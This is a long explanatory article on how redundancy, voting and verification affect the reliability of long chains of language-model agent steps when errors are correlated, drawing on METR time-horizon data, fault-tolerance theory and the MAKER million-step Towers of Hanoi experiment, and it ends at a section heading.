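# Can redundancy and voting make long chains of AI agent steps reliable when model errors are correlated?

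## Why long chains of model calls fail

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A language model agent runs such a model in a loop. Software sends the model a task, carries out the action specified in its reply, such as running a command, editing a file or looking something up, and sends back the result so that the model can choose the next action. A step is one such call, or one small unit of work, whose output the next step depends on. A chain is a sequence of dependent steps that succeeds only if the final result is right. Booking a flight might take a dozen steps, while rewriting a large code base or doing a long calculation by hand can take many thousands.

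Long chains of model calls can fail even when each step is easy, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. Most models answer with an element of chance, so the same request can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. If each step is right 99 times in 100, a chain of 100 steps with no way to catch errors fails more often than it succeeds.

### The arithmetic of compounding

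Write ε for the per-step error rate, the average probability that a single attempt at a step is wrong, and L for the number of steps. If every step succeeds with probability 1 − ε whatever happened before it, two steps in a row both succeed with probability (1 − ε)², and the whole chain succeeds with probability

(1 − ε)^L.

To find how long a chain can be at a target success rate s, set this expression equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

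L = ln s / ln(1 − ε).

| Per-step error rate ε | Success at L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 1,000,000 | Length reached at 50% success | Length reached at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | below 10^−4364 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | below 10^−434 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | about 4 × 10^−44 | 6,931 | 100 |

When the per-step error rate ε is small, a chain of about 0.69/ε steps has an even chance of succeeding, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a chain about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and find it encouraging, because raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test but multiplies the length of task a model can complete.

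Requiring a 99% chance of success instead of 50% shortens the chain by a factor of 69, whatever ε is (last column). A chain of a million steps, a length one experiment with voting has reached, would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million for a 50% chance of success and about one in 100 million for 99%. Measuring the lower rate would take hundreds of millions of trials.

### What the formula leaves out

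The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions, then show a case where the first fails. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answered without intermediate reasoning, its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy fell over the turns, partly because errors already in the context made further errors more likely. Models that reason before they answer did far better, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

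The error rate can also vary without drifting over time. The formula overestimates success when the rate varies between steps in a chain, and underestimates it when the rate varies between chains. Suppose that 99 of the 100 steps in a chain never fail and the remaining one always does. The average error rate is 1%, so the formula gives a 37% success rate, but the true rate is zero. If instead half of all chains have steps that never fail and the other half have steps that fail 2% of the time, the average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of the chains succeed. Predicting a chain's success therefore requires knowing how errors cluster as well as their average rate.

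When an agent reviews its own steps, it can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose it repairs a fraction c of its wrong steps but spoils a fraction d of its right ones. The per-step error rate then changes from ε to ε(1 − c) + (1 − ε)d. If ε is 1% and the agent repairs 90% of its wrong steps without spoiling any right ones, the rate falls to 0.1%, and the chain can be ten times longer with the same chance of success. If the agent also spoils 1% of its right steps, the rate is 1.09%, slightly worse than with no correction.

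### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes two measures of agent performance that can differ widely. For a given task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, while pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

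Reliability is measured by pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. A high pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, helps only someone who can tell which attempts worked. A person who hands over the same kind of job every morning needs it done every morning. Similarly, every step in a chain must succeed for the whole job to succeed. If the L steps are equally hard and fail independently, each with probability ε, the chain succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^L, which is pass^k with L in place of k.

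### How long a task agents can finish

Steps are hard to count in real work, since one agent may do in a single call what another does in ten, so task length is usually measured in human time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent takes. It also excludes bulk work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This makes the time horizon a fair but rough proxy for the length of a chain.

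METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026), drawing on a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

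METR's estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR called any estimate above 16 hours on its previous set of tasks unreliable. Cotra (2026), writing as a METR employee in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Part of the uncertainty comes from the figures for how long the tasks take humans. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest, and Faisal reports that most human times in the new set are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between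 people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The figures so far are for 50% success. At 80%, the tasks are much shorter. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures from METR's report collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Horizons may be shorter still on real tasks than on test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks from their own staff. In that data, the 80% horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart for models of matching capability gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

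Some of that gap exists because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while office tasks are messier. Some of the office tasks may also be impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam discusses.

Even an 80% success rate is far below what each step in a long chain needs, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, but the growth rate doesn't determine how long they are today.

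### A half-life for agents?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple model of how success falls with task length, in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Ord took the model's fit to suggest that agents fail more often on long tasks because those tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them can make the whole task fail.

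If the risk is constant, any one horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is a sixty-ninth of it. An agent with a 40-hour half-life would be 99% reliable on tasks of about 35 minutes. For GPT-5, the constant-risk model gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while METR's figure is 25 minutes.

That miss was part of a pattern. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard tool of survival analysis, to METR's data. The distribution adds a parameter, k, which equals 1 when the risk of failure per minute is constant and is smaller when the risk declines as the task goes on. For every AI model, k was significantly below 1, typically around 0.6; for humans it was about 0.37. Agents therefore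 do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The correction is severe for shorter tasks, which are the ones that matter for reliability. With k at 0.6, the agent with the 40-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull but regards horizons at this level as deeply uncertain. That seems right, because two curves that agree in the middle of the data can differ greatly at its edge.

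A later reanalysis gives another reason to doubt that the risk of failure per minute is fixed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If the risk per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would be as hard as fifteen two-minute tasks in a row.

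The risk per minute can decline without the agent growing more careful as it works, if that risk is low on some tasks and high on others. The success curve then drops quickly while the high-risk tasks fail, and flattens out because the remaining successes come mostly from the low-risk ones. METR's data show differences of this kind. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times, and if each run were an independent fair coin flip, all six would have the same result on only about one task in 32.

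### Vote, check, try again

The natural response to an unreliable step is to spend more than one call on it, and there are three basic ways to do so:

- **Vote:** draw several answers to the same step and keep the most common one, which with two possible answers is a majority vote.
- **Check:** pass the answer to a verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model.
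- **Try again:** throw away a rejected answer and draw a new one.

The extra answers usually come from resampling, which means asking the same model the same question again and getting a new random answer. A new answer is less useful the more often it fails on the same steps as the first. Errors are independent if one attempt's failure doesn't change the probability that another attempt fails. Two attempts with an error rate of 1% each are then both wrong on average once in 10,000 steps. Errors are correlated if they fall on the same steps more often than they would if they were independent. If both attempts always fail together, they are both wrong once in 100 steps, and the second attempt doesn't improve reliability.

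Failures can be correlated even when one attempt doesn't affect another. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the other quarter, for an average of 35%. If attempts were independent at that average rate, two attempts at the same task would both fail 42% of the time. They actually both fail 49% of the time, because a first failure makes it more likely that the task is a hard one. Nguyen and Fithian also allow for correlation between an AI's runs on one task even after accounting for the task's general difficulty, since a particular task can be harder or easier for an AI than its overall ability would suggest.

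If errors were independent, a few extra attempts per step could make far longer chains possible. But METR describes runs in which an agent fails some tasks every time and others never, which suggests that language models' errors are often not independent. The question is whether voting, checking and retrying can still make each step's error rate low enough for a chain of any length when the attempts tend to go wrong in the same places.

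## What fault-tolerance theory promises, and what it assumes

The problem of computing reliably with unreliable parts is much older than language models. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann published an analysis of whether circuits whose components sometimes give the wrong output could still carry out long computations correctly. He guessed that they could because animal brains do so with noisy parts, as Sun (2025) recounts in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*. He proposed running several copies of a circuit and having them vote.

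### The majority gate

A gate is a component that takes in bits, each 0 or 1, and puts out one bit. Von Neumann's majority gate has three inputs and puts out the value that appears at least twice. Suppose three copies of a circuit compute the same bit, and each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η), and all three with probability η³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

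3η² − 2η³.

If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But the gate is also a component, and it can fail too. Let ε now stand for the probability that the gate flips its output. The result is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate flips it. Adding the two cases gives an output error of

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

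In a long computation, the output of one vote becomes an input to the next. If each vote again has three independent inputs, the error rate after many rounds comes from applying this formula over and over. It settles at a fixed point, where the output error equals the input error. Subtracting η from the formula and factoring gives the condition

(1 − 2η) · [(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε] = 0.

One solution is η = 1/2, where the output is a coin flip and all information has gone. The bracket gives two more:

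η = ½ · [1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))].

These solutions are real and distinct only if ε is below 1/6. The smaller one is the useful one, provided it is stable, meaning that nearby error rates move towards it. Each round multiplies a small deviation from a fixed point by the slope of the formula there, which is 6(1 − 2ε)η(1 − η). At the smaller solution this equals 6ε, which is below 1 exactly when ε is below 1/6. At η = 1/2 the slope is 1.5(1 − 2ε), which is above 1 over the same range, so error rates just under one half fall further below it. Once ε reaches 1/6, no low-error fixed point remains, and every error rate below one half rises towards one half.

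| Round of voting | Error rate if ε = 1% | Error rate if ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 1.55% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 1.07% | 35.4% |
| 5 | 1.03% | 37.2% |
| Limit | 1.03% | 50% |

With a gate error of 1%, voting reduces the error rate from 20% to about 1.03% and keeps it there for as long as the computation runs. The rate can't go below 1%, because the last gate can always fail. With a gate error of 20%, the results eventually become no better than chance, even if the inputs are perfect.

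Sun extends the calculation to gates with more inputs, and the highest tolerable gate error rises from 16.7% with three inputs to 23% with five and 27% with seven. William Evans and Leonard Schulman proved that no circuit made of gates with k inputs can compute reliably if the gate error exceeds (1 − 1/√k)/2, which is 21% for three inputs.

### Threshold theorems

A threshold is a component error rate below which redundancy can make a computation of any length reliable. A threshold theorem proves that such a threshold exists for a particular kind of machine and noise, and that the extra hardware grows only slowly with the length of the computation.

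The modern example is quantum computing, which stores information in easily disturbed qubits. Spencer, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance*, put the error rates of current devices between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, while large computations may need rates of one in a billion or lower. Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over several physical ones and repeatedly runs checks that reveal errors without revealing the information. The checks use noisy components too, so it isn't obvious that correction removes more errors than it adds.

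Whether it does depends on how errors combine. Suppose a block of components can absorb any single fault, so that it fails only if at least two components fail. If A counts the pairs of faults that can do damage, and each component fails with probability η, the block fails with probability of at most about Aη². Now build a larger block in which each component is itself a block of this kind. Its error rate is at most A(Aη²)². After ℓ levels the bound is

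(1/A) · (Aη)^(2^ℓ).

If η is below 1/A, the quantity in brackets is below 1 and the bound falls rapidly toward zero as levels are added. With A = 100, the threshold is 1%. Components that fail 0.1% of the time then give error rates of one in 10,000 at the first level, one in a million at the second and one in ten billion at the third. If each level multiplies the number of qubits by seven, three levels need 343 qubits for each logical qubit. A computation a million times longer would need at most one more level.

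The overhead grows slowly but can still be large. The surface code, a widely studied design, has a threshold between 0.1% and 1% and can need 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, according to Spencer and colleagues.

### Which failures may coincide

The calculation above gave two faults a probability of η², which is correct if they are independent. The theorems need only a weaker condition, usually local stochastic noise. As Spencer and colleagues define it, for every set of r components chosen in advance, the probability that all of them fail is at most η^r. Some three components out of a thousand may well fail together, as long as the probability for any particular three is at most η³.

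Independent failures at rate η meet this condition exactly, and some correlated failures also meet it. Suppose components come in pairs that always fail together, and each pair fails once in 10,000 uses, independently of the other pairs. The condition then holds with η = 1%, because 1% squared is one in 10,000. Because of the correlation, the designer must compare 1% with the threshold, even though each component fails only 0.01% of the time.

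A shared cause that disables everything at once is much worse, because adding components doesn't make it rarer, however rare it is. If a power cut knocks out every component once in a million runs, then any three components fail together at least that often, which is compatible with η = 1%. But any ten also fail together at least that often, which requires η to be at least 25%. For a thousand components, η must be at least 98.6%, which is higher than any threshold.

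Physicists have extended the theorems to noise that the η^r condition doesn't describe well. *The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing* (Staudt, 2011) surveys proofs for noise with weak correlations in space and time. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise* proves a threshold even when every qubit interacts with distant ones, provided that the correlations fall off as a power of distance. These results all require large groups of simultaneous failures to be weak or rare.

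The noise condition that a proof needs also depends on what the machine does with the errors it finds. *Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation* considers an adversary who may arrange failures in any pattern within the η^r bound. Such an adversary hardly changes the proven threshold for schemes that correct errors, but can defeat schemes that detect errors and discard the affected runs, because failures that are rare among all runs can be common among the few that survive. Proofs for those schemes therefore need a stricter noise condition. Any method that rejects answers and tries again may have the same problem.

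Whether real hardware meets the conditions is an empirical question, and the mathematician Gil Kalai has long doubted that it does. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026), he considers two qubits linked through a third by two gates, each of which scrambles both of its qubits 0.5% of the time. If the gates fail independently, they scramble both end qubits together 0.0025% of the time (0.5% squared). Kalai conjectures that this reduction is physically impossible and that the joint rate stays near 0.5%. The conjecture is open, though he thinks current devices could test it. Spencer and colleagues point to early experiments in which error correction suppressed errors as the theory predicts.

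### Votes per step in a chain of model calls

Unlike von Neumann's circuit, a chain of model calls can use ordinary code to count the votes. The gate error ε is then practically zero, so the low-error fixed point moves to zero and the limit of 1/6 no longer applies. With two possible answers and independent votes, each vote only needs to be right more than half the time.

The advantage shrinks if counting needs judgement, as when another model must decide whether two differently worded answers agree. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) predicts how often three language models voting on a task will fail, taking voter errors into account. With a perfect voter and no common-cause failures added, the predicted failure rate is between 3.5% and 6.1%. A voter that fails 0.1% of the time raises it by about 0.1 percentage points, but one that fails 10% of the time raises it to between 13% and 16%.

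If the vote counter is reliable, the remaining question is how many votes each step needs. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an answer from the margin γ, the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%, the margin is 0.2.

At a given step, the right answer's lead over a particular wrong answer is the number of votes for the right answer minus the number for the wrong one. The lead grows by at least γ per vote on average, so its expected value after N votes is at least γN, while random scatter grows only as the square root of N. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that the probability of the lead being zero or negative is at most e^(−Nγ²/2).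 If there are A possible wrong answers, the vote fails with probability at most A·e^(−Nγ²/2).

The second half of the argument covers the whole chain. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. A chain of L steps therefore fails with probability of at most L · A · e^(−Nγ²/2). To keep this below a target δ, each step needs

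N ≥ (2/γ²) · ln(AL/δ)

votes. The table gives the result for two possible answers and a 1% chance that the chain fails.

| Margin γ (accuracy of one call) | Votes per step, L = 1,000 | L = 1,000,000 | L = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (90%) | 36 | 58 | 80 |
| 0.2 (60%) | 576 | 922 | 1,267 |
| 0.02 (51%) | 57,565 | 92,104 | 126,643 |

Making the chain a thousand times longer adds a few dozen votes per step at 90% accuracy, whereas cutting the margin to a tenth multiplies the votes by a hundred. The formula overestimates the votes needed. At 90% accuracy and a million steps, it gives 58 votes, while an exact calculation gives 31. The million-step experiment used a related rule, which keeps drawing answers until one leads by a set number of votes.

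A tighter proof could not remove the logarithm of L. Zhao and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which nothing later shows that an earlier step was wrong. On those tasks, any method that samples only at the current step and gets no signal of correctness needs a number of votes that grows logarithmically with L.

The margin must be positive at every step. Suppose a model is 90% accurate at all but one of a million steps, and at that step it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Its average accuracy hardly changes, but voting makes that step more likely to fail. A single call gets it right 40% of the time, a vote of 59 about 6% of the time, and a vote of several hundred almost never.

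The argument doesn't require errors at different steps to be independent, because the union bound holds however they are related. Within a step, resampling gives draws that are independent once the input is fixed, because only the random numbers change. The argument therefore depends entirely on the margin. If a model always fails on one step in 1,000, the probability that all r attempts at a randomly chosen step fail is at least 0.1%, however large r is, so no η below 1 can satisfy the η^r condition for every r.

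Zhao and colleagues' own data show why a positive average margin isn't enough. They had GPT-6 Astra carry out 16-step chains of arithmetic on numbers of up to 16 digits. It erred on 4.9% of steps, a rate that predicts 45% of chains will succeed, and 51 of 100 did. But when the researchers sampled individual steps repeatedly, the share of wrong answers varied so much between steps that no single error rate described the samples. An average error rate can therefore predict how often single-attempt chains succeed without identifying the steps on which voting would fail.

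### Threshold theories for agents

Theories published in 2026 carry threshold results over to systems of several agents. They differ mostly in the errors they exclude at the start.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) assumes that agents may stay silent but are never wrong. It adapts the theory of low-density parity-check codes, which protect digital messages from transmission errors. The paper treats a task as many yes-or-no claims, such as whether each line of a proof is valid. Some agents judge single claims and others check small groups. If a group passes, every claim in it is valid. If it fails and all its claims but one are already confirmed, the remaining claim must be the invalid one. Verdicts spread through the network this way in rounds, and a method called density evolution predicts what share of claims will stay unresolved in a large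 network. The paper uses this to derive how reliable the agents must be to meet a given target.

Smaller networks can get stuck before that. A stopping set is a group of claims that no further round can settle, for example two doubtful lines that appear together in the only failed check. Adding checks that separate the two lines would solve the problem. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also prove that silent agents, silent checkers and lost messages can't be reduced to a single noise level, so a designer has to weigh improvements to each separately. They assume that the network has few short loops, and they exclude confident wrong answers and correlated failures. The theory is therefore better suited to a proof checker that sometimes times out than to a language model that makes mistakes.

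Communication between agents can also spread errors. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) weighs this risk against the benefit of more votes. An agent needs enough neighbours for the majority of their signals to be reliable, but each extra link can give errors another way to spread. For some kinds of network, no arrangement both makes the majority reliable and contains the errors. The theory's voting analysis assumes independent signals, and the experiments with real models, on 36 tasks, measured only how errors spread.

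Von Neumann's result requires several agents to do the same piece of work, so adding agents doesn't always add redundancy. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models trees of agents in which each agent at the bottom gathers a different finding and the agents above pass up summaries. If a summary drops a finding, there is no second copy. The paper estimates from the logs of existing systems that two tiers of agents keep only about 54% of the findings that a single agent would keep.

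*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) has agents repeat the same work and vote on each small action. It assumes that errors are independent, that each call is wrong less than half the time, and that wrong calls don't converge on the same answer. The paper justifies independence by using different random seeds and sampling temperatures, but new seeds draw from a distribution that may favour the same wrong answer every time. If calls for an action are wrong at least half the time, the paper's remedy is to split the action further or give it to a stronger model. That requires knowing which actions have this problem, and a confident vote for a wrong answer looks the same as a confident vote for a right one.

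*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) sets out the most general of these theories, a "decomposition algebra" that builds every system from four operations: doing steps in sequence, voting, checking, and splitting a problem into smaller ones. Voting between two answers has a threshold at 50% accuracy. Checking passes its threshold if the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, because each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by the ratio of those rates.

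Aksu considers a task that splits into three parts at each of four levels, making 121 pieces of work. Each basic call is right 55% of the time, and combining right parts works 90% of the time. Without checks, the success rate is 15% after one level of splitting and 0.3% after two. With a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, requiring each piece to pass seven checks raises the whole task's success rate to 99%. Each piece then takes about nine attempts, because a right answer passes all seven checks only 21% of the time.

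That calculation requires seven checks whose errors are independent, given whether the answer is right. Seven readings by the same model may not meet this condition, and Aksu notes that checks relying on the same evidence add little. When Aksu also drops the independence assumption for voting, the guarantee weakens. Adding votes then lowers the error rate only to the share of cases in which something common to all the voters makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

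## Voting at every step: the million-step experiment

In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used voting at every step of a chain of more than a million model calls, and the chain finished without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called MAKER, and its test on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

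Earlier experiments had made the puzzle a well-known example of compounding errors. When the leading reasoning models of 2025 had to write out the whole list of moves, they usually managed five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves. With more disks, their success rate dropped to zero.

### One move per call

MAKER starts a fresh model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a two-part strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. The model outputs a move and the resulting position, and ordinary code copies that position into the next prompt. The prompt therefore stays about the same length over the million steps, and it never contains the model's earlier mistakes. Sinha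 and colleagues had found that models are more likely to make further mistakes when their earlier ones are in the prompt.

For each step, MAKER keeps drawing answers until one leads every other by k votes. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly. Before counting, MAKER discards responses that are too long or badly formatted and draws replacements, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging.

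### The arithmetic of the race

Suppose that at some step the model gives the right answer with probability p = 1 − ε and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the hardest case for a given p, because the wrong votes never split. Each vote then raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p or lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, and voting stops when the lead reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players with k coins each bet one coin at a time until one of them is broke.

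Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, always with the same factor, so the factor is also the ratio between the total probability of losing and the total probability of winning. The race is certain to end eventually, so the two totals add up to 1, and the right answer wins with probability

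1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A chain of L steps, all with the same p, succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−L).

Setting this equal to a target t and solving for k gives the lead that the vote must require:

k = ln(t^(−1/L) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

For a long chain, t^(−1/L) − 1 is very nearly −ln(t)/L, so k grows with the logarithm of L. Raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the chain length the system can handle by about p/(1 − p), which is 999 if one call in 1,000 is wrong.

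At that error rate, the 20-disk chain without voting succeeds with probability of about 10^−456. Requiring a lead of two reduces the chance of a wrong winner to about one in a million per step, and the whole chain succeeds 35% of the time. A lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion, and the chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. For a 95% target, the formula gives a lead of 2.44, which rounds up to k = 3.

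Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes an average of about k/(2p − 1) votes. The table shows what the 20-disk puzzle needs for a 95% chance of success.

| Error rate of one call | Lead required (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

The race uses fewer calls than a vote of fixed size because it makes extra calls only where the answers disagree. At 90% accuracy, a fixed-size vote needs 31 votes per step to give a million-step chain a 99% chance of success. The race needs a lead of nine, which takes about 11 votes per step on average. The rule comes from the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method that stops sampling as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

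Like a vote of fixed size, the race works only if the right answer is the likeliest one at every step.

### Why the steps are so small

Now let each call make m moves, and let the calls vote on whole sequences of moves. A sequence is entirely right with probability p^m. Its closest rival contains one particular slip and is otherwise right, which has probability (1 − p) · p^(m−1). The ratio between the two is still (1 − p)/p, so the required lead hardly changes. But the two candidates together now attract only a fraction p^(m−1) of the votes. The other responses contain different or additional mistakes and are scattered over many sequences, so the system pays for them without getting any closer to a decision. Meyerson and colleagues put the expected cost of the whole task at about

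c · L · k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1)),

where c is the price of generating one step. With one move per call, the cost grows as L · ln L. With m moves per call, it also grows as p^(−m), which is exponential in m.

The added cost of making several moves per call depends on the error rate. If 10% of single moves are wrong, ten moves per call multiply the cost by 2.6, and a hundred multiply it by about 34,000. If 0.1% are wrong, a hundred moves per call add only 10% to the cost, a thousand multiply it by 2.7, and ten thousand multiply it by about 22,000.

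MAKER's model had an error rate of around 0.1%, so by this formula it could have made dozens of moves per call for almost no extra cost, and possibly for less, since every call has to repeat the same instructions. The better argument for single moves is that models become less accurate as the text they have already produced grows, so the hundredth move in a call is more likely to be wrong than the first. The formula leaves this out because it holds p constant.

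### The run

The researchers first measured error rates for several models on a random subset of steps, which was easy because the strategy fixes the right move in every position. The rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers, had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models. In two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step was wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues took this as a sign that errors seldom coincided, though a sample of that size can easily miss a few bad steps in a million.

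They then ran the whole puzzle with k = 3, drawing at least three answers per step. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero for the first answer and 0.1 for the others. These settings are low, so the votes differed less than they might have at higher ones.

All 1,048,575 moves were right. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts for a high p. Those three rounds accounted for nearly all the cost. A weaker rule, which accepts the first answer to get three votes regardless of its lead, also gave a perfect solution.

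Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The correct move was to move disk 2 from the third peg onto disk 13. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with 14 and ended with 2. In the wrong responses, the model treated 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

The two wrong answers that competed with the right one both contained this move. They differed only in the new position, where one put disk 13 at the start of the list and the other at the end. MAKER only pools votes for answers that match exactly, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates. If MAKER had compared only the moves, it would have pooled those votes against the right answer. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples afterwards.

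Both wrong positions also had a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a few lines of code that check the puzzle's rules could have rejected them without a vote.

### Where the errors coincided

The full run tested independence on far more steps than the 10,000 used for calibration. Meyerson and colleagues counted collisions, steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every step had the same error rate of about one in 1,000 and the votes were independent, a million steps should produce one or two collisions. When the researchers allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), they found many more. The count was highest when they used a lenient parser, a program that extracts the answer from the response and repairs formatting mistakes. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest, "for no apparent reason".

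Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The shortest were about 256 tokens. In a response at step 539,011, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves instead of the one specified in its instructions, and it repeated the same reasoning until it hit the token limit.

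MAKER discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or fails a stricter parser. If a fraction v of responses survives, the cost rises by a factor of 1/v. So few responses were too long that removing them barely changed the average error rate, and k would have been 3 either way. But removing them reduced the number of collisions, a benefit that the average error rate barely reflects.

Meyerson and colleagues' explanation is that rambling and bad formatting both show that the model has become confused. But the stricter parser checks more than the format. The published code rejects any position in which the disks from 1 to 20 don't each appear exactly once, so an answer that loses or duplicates a disk never reaches the vote. This test of correctness is specific to this puzzle, and it may account for some of the fall in collisions. Even together, the two filters don't stop every shared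 error, since the wrong answers at step 10,241 passed both.

### How much the puzzle helped

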